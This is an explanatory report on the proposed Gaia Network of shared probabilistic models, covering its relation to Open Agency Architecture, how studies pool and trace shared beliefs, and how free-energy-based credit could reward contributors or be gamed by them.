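# Rafael Kaufmann's "Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer": how the proposed network of scientific models would work

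## What is the Gaia Network, and why did it need a second explanation?

The Gaia Network is a proposed web of probabilistic models. People would publish and connect models on it, much as they publish and link pages on the World Wide Web. Each model would be a program that estimates something about a particular part of the world, such as one field or all maize farms. The connections between models would carry beliefs, which are estimates with their uncertainty attached. A farmer, a scientist or an AI system could then query the network for the likely results of an action before taking it. *Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer*, which Rafael Kaufmann published with Roman Leventov in January 2024, is the plainest account of the idea. Kaufmann tells much of it in the present tense, as if from a few years in the future, but he says in a footnote that nobody had yet deployed the network on a large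 scale.

Kaufmann came to the idea from software for farming and conservation. In a white paper for the company Digital Gaia, he and its team say the company was founded in 2022 and aims for a "regenerative" economy, meaning one that restores the ecosystems it depends on. They argue that people have lasting incentives to overuse nature, and that no ministry or land trust can credibly act on nature's behalf, because the damage reaches people much later than the profits do. They proposed a "Natural Intelligence Network" of software agents, each tied to one place and acting somewhat like that land's representative in the economy. The Gaia Network extends this design from land to any system that somebody can model. Leventov, an independent researcher on intelligence and agency, is a founding member of the Gaia Consortium, the group of people and organisations that formed around the project.

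The two first presented the design to AI safety researchers in *Gaia Network: a practical, incremental pathway to Open Agency Architecture*. GreaterWrong (2023), an alternative site for reading the forum LessWrong, dates the post 20 December 2023. Each participant in the network (a "Gaia agent" in the post, a node in later sections of this report) must contain a model and a machine-readable statement of what the model is about, namely which sensors and data feed it and which equipment, if any, it controls. The Gaia Protocol is the set of operations for publishing, querying and updating these models, and its role in the network is roughly that of HTTP on the Web. HTTP can carry any content, but a Gaia model must express its estimates in a form that other nodes can read as probabilities. Two nodes could host rival models of the same soil, and users would choose whichever predicted better for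 them, rather than share a single agreed version of the truth as on Wikipedia.

### The statistics the design relies on

A parameter is an unknown number in a model, for example the average maize yield of a region. The prior is the probability distribution for that number before new data come in. Suppose a farmer puts the yield at 8 tonnes per hectare, give or take 2. The harvest then comes in at 10 tonnes, and the farmer knows that one season's figure can also be off by about 2. The posterior is the distribution after taking the harvest into account. If both uncertainties follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, the rule is to weight each figure by one over its variance, the square of the "give or take":

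(8/4 + 10/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/4) = 9 tonnes, give or take 1.4.

The estimate depends heavily on the prior. The same harvest would move it to 9.9 with a nearly flat prior of 8 give or take 10, but only to 8.1 with a sharp prior of 8 give or take 0.5. Most scientific models contain many parameters that the study is not testing, and a scientist wants sharp, well-supported priors for those. The network's basic service is to supply such priors from other people's studies.

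Most of the models are hierarchical, meaning that specific quantities depend on more general ones. Kaufmann's main example is a plant geneticist testing a new strain of maize. The yield of one field in one season depends on the strain's average yield across all fields, which depends on how much the genetic technique tends to raise yields. The geneticist uses priors for the general quantities to predict the yield of each field, then uses the harvest figures to revise the estimates of those quantities. The technique's effect is the quantity worth sharing because it isn't specific to one study.

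The models are also meant to be causal, so that people can use them to answer "what if" questions. If farmers spread the most fertiliser on the fields with the poorest soil, the records would show heavy fertiliser alongside low yields, and a model that only tracked correlations would predict higher yields from spreading less. A causal model represents poor soil as the cause of both, so it can estimate how more fertiliser would affect a given field.

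The Gaia Network proposal also draws on active inference, a theory in which an agent perceives and acts by minimising free energy. Free energy is a measure of mismatch between the agent's model and the world. In the 2024 AXRP podcast episode *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit traces the theory to neuroscience and to Karl Friston, among others.

### Open Agency Architecture and the first post

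The first post drew on the Open Agency Architecture (OAA), a plan for getting the benefits of very capable AI while strictly limiting its risks. Chipmonk, Leventov and niplav's *Open Agency Architecture* credits the plan to David "davidad" Dalrymple and Eric Drexler, among others. Under OAA, AI systems somewhat below general human ability would help build a detailed simulation of the world. People would specify in coarse terms what they want and which outcomes count as catastrophes. Developers would train an AI inside the simulation and formally verify there that it respects those limits before anyone carried out its plans in the real world. Dalrymple's stated aim is to get through the period of acute danger from AI, a narrower goal than building an AI that fully shares human values.

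Leventov and Kaufmann accept that aim but object that OAA lists formal requirements without explaining who would meet them or why anyone would bother. They argue that Gaia could reach the same goals piecemeal.

Their biggest change is to the loop of observing and acting. OAA has one enormous loop for the whole of civilisation, with building the world model at one end and carrying out plans at the other. In Gaia, each node would run its own small loop. A farm's node, for example, would take in the farm's data, update its model and recommend what to plant. Leventov and Kaufmann expect this to keep models accurate, because each is soon tested against reality. They call this "epistemic skin in the game". This is a good argument for farms, since every harvest is a test. It applies less well to the events OAA exists to prevent. A model that predicts whether an AI system's plan would end in catastrophe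 has no such series of outcomes to learn from, so its accuracy would have to come from whatever it shares with models that have been tested against reality.

Gaia would also be less formal than OAA. Dalrymple favours infra-Bayesian models, which extend ordinary probability theory to cases where the modeller can commit only to a range of distributions rather than one. Leventov and Kaufmann are open to these but would start with approximate Bayesian inference, which existing software supports, and switch if the newer tools mature. Their approach would not provide proofs, but they argue that proofs about an oversimplified model can create false certainty. They also think Gaia should be compared with present practice, in which agencies, companies and think tanks each keep their own risk analyses and exchange very little. Gaia could well improve on that, but this is a lower standard than OAA's,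 since OAA's main attraction is its guarantee.

The remaining difference between Gaia and OAA is economic. Leventov and Kaufmann ask who would train and deploy OAA's policies, what legal status those policies would have, and whether the scheme amounts to a planned economy. Gaia could work through existing institutions. A financial regulator, for instance, can tell banks to change how they model risk. Scientists and firms would contribute models because it was profitable. Leventov and Kaufmann doubt that the alternative, a scientific collaboration like the physics laboratory CERN, could grow a thousandfold without breaking down. They concede that relying on markets may make Gaia riskier than OAA in one way, because open competition to build better nodes would strengthen the pressure to turn them into artificial general intelligences.

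### A reader asks for one concrete case

The December post was long and abstract, and its one extended example was in an appendix. In the comments, a reader whom Kaufmann addressed as Steven called the whole thing "very confusing" and asked for five made-up Gaia agents, with an explanation of what somebody would gain from each. One author pointed to a list that included an agent that recommends things to read, another that gives investment advice, and an energy agent that uses spot prices and weather forecasts to decide when to store power and when to use it.

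Steven answered that people could already build all of these without having heard of Gaia, and asked what the network would add. The author admitted that a network with few models on it would offer little or no advantage, and thought it more promising for startups to build such tools independently at first. They could agree on a shared protocol once they had grown large enough to want each other's information. The protocol would then spare them from negotiating every exchange separately. It would also make economic activity more transparent, leaving less room for a rogue AI.

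The commercial case for the network rested on lowering transaction costs, which include finding a partner, agreeing on terms and checking what one receives. Steven asked for an example, ideally about a specific person, invented if need be, who is building a specific AI tool and runs into a specific transaction cost that Gaia lowers. A real developer who recognised the problem would be even better. After trying to read all the linked material, Steven was "currently unable to generate even one made-up anecdote like that".

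Kaufmann replied by describing Digital Gaia's own work. The company was building software for farmers and for the leaders of land-restoration projects, who earn money by showing donors or carbon-credit buyers that their work has helped the environment. Buyers have trouble checking these claims. Many companies sell AI tools that claim to measure the benefits, but according to Kaufmann all of them are closed systems, and none gives outsiders a reason for its figures that they can verify. Users cannot find out why the software credited a hectare with a certain tonnage of soil carbon, or why it recommended rotating soybeans with alfalfa over growing maize alone. Kaufmann blamed this lack of trustworthy measurement for massive underinvestment in conservation. With Gaia, the first farmers to join would get a rationale they could check, built from published science. Each later farm would add its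 own estimates, making the shared figures more precise. Kaufmann reported that a pilot had confirmed those first steps, and promised a follow-up post.

The farmer example does answer the request, since it includes a person, a cost and a mechanism, but it is less clear what it shows about the network. The farmer's benefit on the first day comes from an open model and the published literature, and a single company could offer both without any network. The network starts to contribute when other farms' results sharpen the estimates, which fits the earlier admission that an empty network is worth little. The authors' side also offered an invented case that depends more on the network itself, in which a startup with a nutrition app wants to sell anonymised data to hedge funds and has to negotiate with each fund separately. The cost there clearly comes from dealing with many strangers, but the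 startup needs a marketplace for data, and shared scientific models play little part in that.

### What the primer changed

*Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer* (2024) appeared on LessWrong on 18 January, four weeks after the first post, and on the Effective Altruism Forum on 26 January. Kaufmann acknowledges at the start that the earlier post concentrated on the "what" and the "why" and hardly touched the "how". The primer puts the reader in a series of jobs, starting with a plant geneticist who has a table of eight harvests and a sketch of the program that analyses them. Later the reader becomes an analyst at a foundation deciding which studies deserve a prize, then the manager of a 30,000-hectare farm choosing what to plant, and then the head of a food company worried about droughts.

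The primer also changed the order of the argument. The first explanation, in December, presented Gaia as a route to safe AI that would also help science and business. In the primer, science comes first and is meant to justify the project by itself. Kaufmann points out that the world employs 8.8 million researchers and spends 1.7% of its GDP on research, so even a modest gain in efficiency would be worth a lot. Better decisions for farms and companies come next. AI safety appears only in the fourth part, as a "fringe benefit". Once people have built models and shared their preferences for everyday reasons, the same network could help judge whether an AI system's proposed action is safe. The last part extends the idea to the "metacrisis", a name for the world's large problems taken together with their common causes.

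This makes the proposal easier to test. A small trial could settle whether maize breeders find shared priors useful, and nobody needs to care about AI risk to take part. But the proposal now relies more heavily than the December post did on the assumption that the models people will pay for are the ones a safety check would need. Demand for yield forecasts will produce good models of crops, but it seems less likely to produce a model of how an AI system might misuse a laboratory.

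Kaufmann acknowledges that the primer omits mathematics and implementation details, and that it skims over what Kaufmann calls the "hard parts", the economics and the modelling of trust. For the claim that the network would converge on the truth and withstand bad actors, the primer refers readers to the December post, which gives a self-described heuristic argument. It covers only models whose parameters have names that reflect their meaning, leaving black-box models such as neural networks to a future article. This last omission is large because nodes would exchange beliefs by attaching their parameters to a shared list of defined quantities, and the individual weights of a neural network mostly don't correspond to anything such a list could define.

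Agustín Covarrubias, who commented on the Effective Altruism Forum after spending about two hours with both posts, called the primer a great improvement on the first explanation. But he remained deeply sceptical that the project would ever spread beyond a few niche users.

The LessWrong copy of *Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer* is missing its footnotes, and a notice at the start directs readers to the Effective Altruism Forum for them. The nineteen footnotes contain much of the technical content, including what "pooling" the results of several studies means and how models with different definitions could still exchange results. The warning that the network does not yet exist at scale is also in a footnote, so readers of the LessWrong copy get the story from the future without it.

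## How does a study share what it has learned with other studies?

The primer's plant geneticist tests the new strain of maize using eight harvests from four fields over two seasons. Kaufmann invented the figures and gives no units for yield or rainfall.

| Field | Strain | Soil | 2023 yield (rainfall) | 2024 yield (rainfall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martha's Meadow | control | good | 20 (0.5) | 18 (0.4) |
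| Ada's Acres | control | bad | 15 (0.8) | 12 (0.1) |
| Peter's Patch | experimental | good | 35 (0.4) | 41 (0.4) |
| Lee's Lot | experimental | bad | 33 (0.1) | 34 (0.2) |

The control strain averages 16.25 units and the experimental strain 35.75, a raw improvement of 19.5 units, or 120%. Soil doesn't explain the difference, because each strain grew on one good field and one bad one. The experimental fields also had less rain on average. But no field grew both strains, so the strain's effect can't be separated from the effect of anything peculiar to Peter's Patch or Lee's Lot.

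### From the table to a published posterior

The geneticist writes the model as a short program with a prior for each unknown number. The unknowns include the average yield of the old strain (the control), the effects of soil and rainfall, and `deltayield`, how much more the new strain yields on average than the old one.

The geneticist connects the model to the network by adding an annotation above it. The annotation links `deltayield` to `YieldImprovementPct` in the Gaia Ontology, the shared list of defined quantities. It also specifies maize as the species and CRISPR, a gene-editing method, as the intervention. Each entry in the ontology has an exact definition and example code, so the geneticist can check that it is the right one.

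When the program runs, it queries the network for the pooled distribution of that quantity, which combines the posteriors of all the studies that have published one. It uses this as the prior, fits its model to the eight harvests and produces a new posterior. The geneticist publishes the study by committing it to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The network's software then saves the posterior of each annotated parameter and sends it to sibling studies, such as those of other gene-edited maize strains, which revise their own estimates. It also sends the posterior to more general models that use the parameter, such as a forecast of how crop technology will affect the world's food supply.

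A new study affects the pooled mean most when there are few others. If all studies are weighted equally, the second moves the mean halfway to its own result, while the hundredth moves it a hundredth of the way.

The parameter in this example, `deltayield`, is an odd choice because it is the hypothesis under test. Kaufmann describes the usual practice as giving such a hypothesis a flat prior, and he warns against building the hoped-for result into the prior. He concedes in a footnote that importing a prior for `deltayield` influences the result, and adds that the geneticist can switch the annotation off to see what the study's own data contribute.

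The printed program also has a bug. It calculates a base yield for each strain but omits it from the last line, which predicts the harvest. The harvests therefore cannot affect `deltayield`, and its posterior would equal its prior. This is only pseudocode and the bug is easy to fix, but on a live network the node would import the pooled distribution and publish it unchanged as if it were a new finding.

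Each study on the network is a node, identified by its context, a machine-readable statement of what its model is about. A context can be concrete, such as one piece of farmland, or abstract, such as all farms.

The geneticist keeps the table of harvests, since the node exports only updates to its annotated parameters. Kaufmann compares this to federated learning, in which many computers train a shared model without handing over their data. This gives the data in small studies little protection. In the earlier example, one harvest moves a farmer's estimate from 8 to 9 tonnes per hectare, and anyone who knows the prior can work backwards from the published posterior to the harvest of 10.

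### Why a shared name is not enough

In the primer's example, `deltayield` is a difference in units, but the name of its ontology entry ends in "Pct", for per cent. Suppose the network's pooled estimate is an improvement of 20%, give or take 5. The geneticist's program would import this as 20 units, give or take 5. The harvests show a difference of 19.5 units, so the study would seem to confirm the earlier work, although 20% of the control yield is only about 3 units. The geneticist would then publish a figure close to 19.5, and other studies would read it as a percentage, with no reason to suspect a mistake.

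Kaufmann's remedy is the lens model, a separate model that translates between two definitions of a quantity. Any contributor may publish one. Some differences are purely technical, such as when the same model is written differently in two programs. In the maize case, however, the lens has to divide `deltayield` by the control average, which is itself uncertain, and the example annotates only `deltayield`. The node would have to publish both parameters and the correlation between their errors, because an overestimate of the control yield makes the difference look too small.

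The percentage also depends on the soil. The new strain yields 19 units more than the control on good soil, a gain of 100%, and 20 units more on bad soil, a gain of 148%. If another study reports a gain of 100% without recording the soil, that could mean 13.5 units or 19, and no lens could determine which. Kaufmann accepts that differences in meaning make some loss in translation inevitable, and wants the lens model to account for the loss and "absorb" it, but he doesn't explain how. One natural way would be for the lens to output a wider distribution covering both 13.5 and 19, which a sensible pooling rule would give less weight.

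Other translations have no formula. Kaufmann mentions drought tolerance as another quantity to annotate. One laboratory might measure it as the yield lost in a dry year, another as the share of plants that survive. Building a lens between the two would be a separate research project, because it would need data from fields where someone had measured both.

### Pooling two results that disagree

Now suppose that two studies use the same definition but disagree about the answer. The first puts the improvement at 20 and the second at 10, each with a variance of 4 (give or take 2), and both distributions are normal. Kaufmann calls the pooled distribution a "sort of weighted average". His footnote explains that it averages the parameters of the distributions, such as their means and variances, rather than the distributions themselves, though he leaves room for other combinations. The choice of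 rule makes a large difference:

| Rule | Mean | Variance | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the means and the variances | 15 | 4 | The second study adds no certainty, for example because both rest on the same evidence |
| Average the distributions (a mixture) | 15 | 29 | One of the two results applies, but nobody knows which |
| Multiply the distributions | 15 | 2 | The studies are independent evidence about the same number |

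The mixture's variance is the original 4 plus 25, the squared distance of each mean from 15.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when common pooling rules give the right answer and checked the results in simulations. Averaging probabilities is right when the reports describe alternative cases, for example when one maize trial took place on clay and the other on sand, and a farmer doesn't know which soil is closer to the farm's own. The improvement is then probably near 10 or near 20, and hardly ever 15.

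Multiplying probability distributions is the right way to combine independent evidence. *How to Combine Independent Data Sets for the Same Quantity* (2010) explains why the result is narrower than either input by comparing it to two laboratories that keep measuring and record only the values on which they nearly agree.

When the variances are equal, Kaufmann's rule gives the same result as geometric pooling, which multiplies the distributions and then takes a root. Tammet and colleagues illustrate the difference between geometric pooling and multiplication alone with two test runs of an AI model, which failed 12 of 20 tasks in one run and 18 of 20 in the other. Geometric pooling treats these results as 15 failures in 20 tasks, while multiplication alone treats them as 30 in 40. Multiplication alone is right only if the two runs used different tasks.

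There is a case for combining studies cautiously. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) proved in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* that mixtures and geometric pools always score at least as well as their members do on average, where the score is the logarithm of the probability density given to what happens. Simply multiplying the studies' distributions lacks this guarantee, since it halves the variance even when the second study repeats the first.

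Under Kaufmann's rule, a thousand studies with a variance of 4 would still pool to a variance of 4. The pooled estimate would never be more precise than a typical study's, which undercuts the promise that each new farm makes the shared figures more precise. The rule also ignores the quality of studies, unless the weights that each node gives to other studies correct for it. With equal weights, a study with an estimate of 20 and a variance of 1 and another with an estimate of 10 and a variance of 100 would pool to an estimate of 15 with a variance of 50.5, which is much less precise than the first study alone.

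Multiplication has a different problem here, because it gives a confident answer (15, give or take 1.4) that lies 2.5 standard deviations from either study's own estimate. *bayprior* (2026), which describes software for building priors from expert opinion, measures the overlap between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between these two studies is 0.04, and the paper warns that pooling at low overlap may hide a real disagreement.

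Partial pooling, which Kaufmann mentions in another footnote, seems to fit the maize case better. It assumes that each strain has its own true effect and these effects vary around a common average. If their variance is 12, the first study's estimate moves from 20 to 18.75 and the second's from 10 to 11.25. The estimated common average is 15, with a variance of 8. A thousand such studies would give a very precise estimate of the average, but a geneticist predicting a new strain's effect would still be uncertain because of the variance of 12 between strains. The network would therefore have to publish that variance as well as the average.

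### Counting the same evidence twice

On the Gaia Network the studies are not independent, because each starts from the results of the others. Suppose the first study has published its 20 with a variance of 4. The second takes this as its prior and adds its own data, which alone would give 10 with a variance of 4. It arrives at 15 with a variance of 2, the correct answer from all the evidence. If the network now multiplies the two published posteriors, it counts the first study's data twice:

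(20/4 + 15/2) ÷ (1/4 + 1/2) = 16.67, with a variance of 1.33.

The pool has moved towards whoever published first, and it looks more certain than the evidence warrants.

The error also compounds over repeated exchanges. *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference* (Wu, Imani and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of robots that explore a shared environment and exchange beliefs about it. When *n* robots multiply their posteriors, they count their shared starting belief *n* times, and the next round begins from the inflated result. In simulations with three robots mapping a field, the robots became so certain of their map that they stopped exploring, which left an error of 0.727, compared with 0.330 with the correction. In a rock-collecting task that began from a wrong shared belief, the correction raised the accuracy of the final beliefs from 72% to 95%. When the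 shared belief was right, it did not change the robots' performance.

*Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024) reports the same fault in simulated active inference agents. Two agents started with a slight expectation that an object was in one of two places. Neither could gather more evidence, but both became steadily surer as they exchanged posteriors. In another run, four agents began with a strong belief in one location, and all eventually went there because incoming messages outweighed the observations that could have ruled it out. Both problems disappeared when the agents shared only the evidence from their observations and left out their priors. Over all combinations of starting positions and object locations, however, agents found the object about equally often with either method.

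The primer has no formula for removing the imported part. Kaufmann does recognise that somebody must keep track of where imported information came from, and switching off the annotation would give the study's own result. Federated Bayesian methods spell out the missing step. In partitioned variational inference, as Swaroop, Khan and Doshi-Velez (2025), in *Connecting Federated ADMM to Bayes*, set it out, each participant keeps a "site", which represents what its own data have contributed:

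new site = old site × (new posterior ÷ imported distribution)

pooled distribution = original prior × all the sites

The second maize study has no old site, so it divides its posterior by what it imported. The posterior's precision, one over its variance, is 1/2, and subtracting the imported precision of 1/4 leaves 1/4. The study's site therefore has a variance of 4, and its mean is 10, the same as in the study's data. With a flat original prior, multiplying the two sites gives back the posterior, which has a mean of 15 and a variance of 2. When the study adds another harvest, it updates its existing site instead of submitting a second one.

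This is exact for normal distributions. In more complicated models, the sites are approximations, and the participants need several rounds of exchange. *Federated ADMM from Bayesian Duality* (2025) warns that some algorithms of this general kind can diverge with a badly chosen step size.

Division can also fail if the pool has changed since the second study imported it. Suppose the pool's precision has risen to 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 from the study's 0.5 leaves a negative precision, which means a negative variance. *Explainable Federated Bayesian Causal Inference and Its Application in Advanced Manufacturing* (2025) reports negative variances in a related method and restructures the calculation to prevent them. Wu and colleagues avoid division by having each robot send only the change that its new data made, which the other robots add to their shared belief.

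Another option is to give each analysis only a fraction of the prior, so that the fractions multiply to give the full prior. *Variational Consensus Monte Carlo for Bayesian Mixture* (2026) examines this for data divided into a fixed number of parts. This approach suits Gaia less well, because new studies would keep joining and nobody could set the fractions in advance.

If nobody knows how far two results overlap, a node can combine them with a cautious rule called covariance intersection. Wu and colleagues tested a version in which a team of mapping robots adds the average of the robots' new precision instead of the total. When the robots also coordinated their routes, the mapping error was 0.134, against 0.129 for the exact method, a difference within noise. A Gaia node with poor records might therefore lose little accuracy by using this rule, though its uncertainty would be overstated.

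### Recording where a belief came from

To remove an imported prior, a node needs a record of exactly what it imported, which the current pool can't replace. In the primer, each study keeps an update chain, an append-only sequence of its successive posteriors. Kaufmann contrasts this with a blockchain, where participating computers must almost always agree on the entire shared record. A currency needs that agreement because two people can't both spend the same coin. Two nodes can hold different estimates of maize yield without conflict, and independent evidence adds up to the same total in any order.

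Kaufmann expects every update to reach the whole network in the end, and calls this eventual consistency. Nodes could still report different pooled distributions, because they could weigh the same studies differently.

A node should add each piece of evidence only once, though the order may not matter. Wu and colleagues note that when robots receive only some of each other's messages, each must record which contributions it has already added. Even a perfect record of imports would not stop a node from counting shared data twice. If two maize studies used the same trial fields, their evidence would still overlap after both had removed their priors. Tammet and colleagues show a similar problem with lines of reasoning that share premises. Once someone has combined two of them into a single number, that number is not enough to work out their overlap with a third. Nodes would need to identify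 the underlying data sets when they pass on their distributions.

A 2023 architecture draft by Kaufmann and the Digital Gaia team describes a fuller record. After each round of inference, the software stores the model, its context and the resulting belief updates in an append-only database, with cryptographic signatures. The software computes the record's identifier from its contents (content addressing), so changing one digit would change the identifier. If the stored context includes the imported prior, another node could look up that prior and divide out the right distribution.

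The draft suggests verifying the inference with random audits or zero-knowledge proofs. A zero-knowledge proof could let the geneticist convince others that a posterior follows from a secret table under a public model, without revealing the table. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025) cautions that such proofs often need a lot of computing power. *CoSMeTIC* (2026) nevertheless applied them to statistical tests for clinical research, including one that compares two logistic regression models, and got the same results at every level of numerical precision it tried.

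If a model relies on random sampling, a dishonest author could rerun it until it gave a convenient answer. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) describes a way to prevent this. The participant commits to its data and its own share of the random numbers before receiving the server's share.

None of this proves that the data are true. If the geneticist typed 61 instead of 41 for Peter's Patch, the experimental average would rise by 5 units and the proof would still be valid. The 2023 draft claims that its records would let nodes reuse each other's beliefs in a "zero-trust" manner. This is true of the calculation, but a node would still have to trust whoever weighed the harvest or find an independent check on the weight.

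### Letting the node assemble its own model

The primer's geneticist writes the whole model by hand. In the 2023 draft, contributors instead publish components called skills. One skill might describe how rainfall affects growth, and another how pests spread. To work out which skills to use, the node assigns probabilities to those that could apply to its piece of land and to the ways of connecting them, and updates these probabilities as data come in. If models that include the pest skill predict harvests better, their probability rises. At the same time, the node estimates the unknown quantities inside each skill, such as the current number of pests.

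The number of possible models grows quickly with the number of optional skills. Ten skills allow 1,024 selections, before counting the ways to connect them. The draft relies on the shared ontology to restrict which structures the node considers.

This flexibility makes sharing harder, because the meaning of a parameter depends on what else is in the model. In the four experimental harvests, a straight-line fit on rainfall alone gives 17.4 extra units of yield per unit of rain. Adding soil type to the model cuts this to 10, because the field with good soil also had more rain. Two nodes could attach these figures to the same ontology entry for the effect of rainfall, and a pooling rule would treat them as conflicting estimates of rainfall's effect on maize. Because the draft's record stores the whole model with each belief update, somebody could at least trace the difference to the missing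 soil term.

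## How would the network credit, trust and pay its contributors?

A node that imports estimates from strangers needs a way to measure which estimates helped. Kaufmann proposes a single score for this, free energy reduction (FER). Each node would record how much each contribution lowered that node's free energy. These records would help determine how much weight nodes give each study, which studies foundations reward with prizes, and eventually the price of knowledge.

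### What free energy measures

Let x be something a node wants to know, such as the yield gain from a new strain, and let o be what it has observed. The node's model assigns a joint probability p(x,o), which is the prior for x multiplied by the probability of observing o if x were the true value. The node's current belief about x is a distribution q(x). Its variational free energy is

F(q) = E_q[ln q(x) − ln p(x,o)],

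where E_q means the average over possible values of x, weighted by q. The −ln p(x,o) term is large when q favours values that clash with the prior or fit the observations badly. The ln q(x) term grows as q narrows, so it penalises certainty that the evidence doesn't support.

Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, rearrange this into the distance between q and the exact posterior, minus ln p(o). The evidence, p(o), is the probability the model assigned to the observations before the node received them. If the node has found the exact posterior, the distance is zero and the free energy is −ln p(o), which measures how unexpected the data were under the model. Free energy is measured in nats. A gain of one nat in ln p(o) makes the observations about 2.7 times as probable, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

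Free energy is a convenient unit of account because a node can calculate it without knowing the exact posterior, and many inference programs already minimise it. It also applies to any probabilistic model, whether of soil or supply chains. But Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, point out that one could design many other error measures with the same minimum. So although minimising free energy is a sound way to arrive at a belief, the size of the reduction isn't necessarily a fair price for whatever caused it.

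Expected free energy is the corresponding quantity for actions an agent has not yet taken. It is low for plans likely to bring about the outcomes the agent prefers, and for plans that would teach the agent a lot. Kaufmann and Leventov want to use it to value information that improves decisions.

### Scoring one contribution

Suppose a node runs its own trial and observes a gain of 18 units, with a noise variance of 4. For normal distributions, the log evidence is

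ln p(18) = −½ ln(2πs) − (18 − m)² ÷ 2s,

where m is the mean of the prior and s is its variance plus 4.

| Prior | Log evidence | Credit (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The node's own vague prior: mean 0, variance 100 | −4.80 | |
| Accurate import: mean 17, variance 4 | −2.02 | +2.78 |
| Confident wrong import: mean 40, variance 4 | −32.21 | −27.41 |
| Accurate import counted twice: mean 17, variance 2 | −1.90 | +2.90 |

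The accurate import made the observed result 16 times as probable. The wrong one lost ten times as much credit as the accurate one gained, because its prediction was both far off and confident.

The credit is "subjective" because the receiving node computes it from its own model and data. A node that already had a good estimate would give the accurate study less credit, and a node that observed 40 would reward the inaccurate one.

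Every row of the table uses the same observation and changes only the prior. *Bayesian model reduction* (2018) gives a way to compare priors without refitting the model, which *BMRS* (2024) applies to pruning neural networks. The node averages the ratio of the new prior to the old one over the posterior it already has, then takes the logarithm.

Comparing a node's free energy before and after new data arrive is a different calculation that can give absurd results. The project's working notes, an unfinished document from late 2023, define the value of new data this way. Suppose the node has used the accurate import and seen the 18, and then observes a second 18. Its free energy rises from 2.02 to 3.86 nats because it now has two observations to account for, even though the second was almost exactly what it expected. Scoring the old and new beliefs against all the data instead would give a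 difference that is never negative and mostly measures how far the belief moved. The second 18 would be worth 0.06 nats, and a false report of 60 would be worth about 75. For updates to models, the notes do keep the data fixed, as the table does.

### Copies, replications and false names

In the last row of the table, an exact copy of the accurate study scores 0.12 nats when the node wrongly treats it as independent evidence. An independent replication that also found 17 with a variance of 4 would score the same, so the score doesn't distinguish copying from replication.

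Copying is a poor strategy in the long run, though. If the original study states its uncertainty accurately, a copy earns a little about two times in three but loses more the rest of the time, for an average loss of about 0.02 nats, because the logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence. If nodes instead paid for the uncertainty a contribution removed, the copy would always earn 0.35 nats for halving the variance. Kaufmann's informal description of FER as a flow of "uncertainty reduction" fits either rule, so a working protocol would have to specify which one it uses.

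*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Its scheme pays each data source for how much the source's data raises the log-likelihood of a validation set that the source hasn't seen. A source then expects to earn most by submitting its true data, if everyone agrees on the model, the validation data fit that model and the other sources are honest. In the paper's experiments, sources earned more by submitting their data honestly than by withholding half of it, adding noise to it or submitting it three times. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the validation set, withholding or corrupting data sometimes paid better.

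The receiving node's own harvest could serve as the Gaia Network's hidden validation set, but only if contributors can't work it out before they submit. A contributor who inferred the harvest figure of 18 from the node's published posterior could submit an estimate of 18 with almost no variance and score 3.19 nats, more than the honest study, without growing any maize. Nodes should therefore score a contribution only on data that arrive after it.

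Credit also depends on the order in which studies arrive. In the example, the first study earns 2.78 nats and its replication earns 0.12, and they would swap scores if their order were reversed. The working notes describe this as acceptable because a piece of information is worth different amounts to a node at different times. But scoring this way would be a bad rule for funding science, where replications are often worth paying for.

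The Shapley value avoids the problem by averaging each contributor's added value over every possible order, which gives each contributor 1.45 nats here. Sim and colleagues use it to reward unique data. In one simulated case, a source whose 250 data points all duplicated another source's scored slightly higher than a source with 300 unique points when each was valued alone (0.135 against 0.131), but lower under the Shapley value (0.042 against 0.049).

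The Shapley value rewards people for inventing identities, as *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) explains. If two contributors hold the same data, they split the credit equally. If one of them registers again under a second name, the credit is split three ways and that contributor gets two-thirds. Paying each contributor only for what the network would lose without them removes this incentive, but then two contributors with the same data both get nothing.

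False names would also let people profit from planting errors. Someone could publish the estimate of 40 under one name, abandon that name along with its debt, and then publish the correct figure under another. A node that had adopted the 40 would credit the correction with 30.2 nats. Sim and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each source submits only once, which isn't a safe assumption in an open network.

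### How nodes would choose whom to trust

Kaufmann lets each node set its own weights for other studies with a metamodel, a model of how much each contribution should count. The simplest kind is a "beauty contest", which adds up the FER that other nodes have credited to a study. A web-of-trust metamodel checks the pattern of who credits whom for fraud and clusters of poor work. More elaborate metamodels estimate a study's quality from outside evidence, such as the publisher's credentials, an analysis of the code or a third party's check of the data.

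Even a crude trust model helps a lot when the node has its own data. Suppose the node gives each source a 90% chance of being sound and uses its vague prior for the remaining 10%. The wrong import then loses 2.3 nats instead of 27.4, while the accurate one still gains 2.68. After the single observation of 18, the node's trust in the accurate source rises from 90% to 99.3%, and its trust in the other falls to almost zero.

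A node without relevant data has to rely on other nodes' assessments, which are hard to check because credit is subjective and the underlying data can stay private. Ten nodes under one person's control could all report enormous gains from that person's study. A beauty contest would accept the reports as given. A web-of-trust metamodel might detect that the ten nodes mostly credit each other, but the same is true of the members of any small, honest research field.

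Nodes with different metamodels would at first report different pooled distributions. Kaufmann expects that, as evidence builds up about which metamodels work, nodes will eventually settle on the same one for each kind of parameter.

### Prizes and grants

In the primer, an analyst at a foundation uses these records to recommend studies for a prize. The analyst looks at the net flow of FER out of each model, which measures how much the study reduced uncertainty elsewhere on the network. This measure has an advantage over citation counts, which can rise when other papers refute a famous but wrong one. On the network, that paper would receive negative credit from every node whose data contradicted it.

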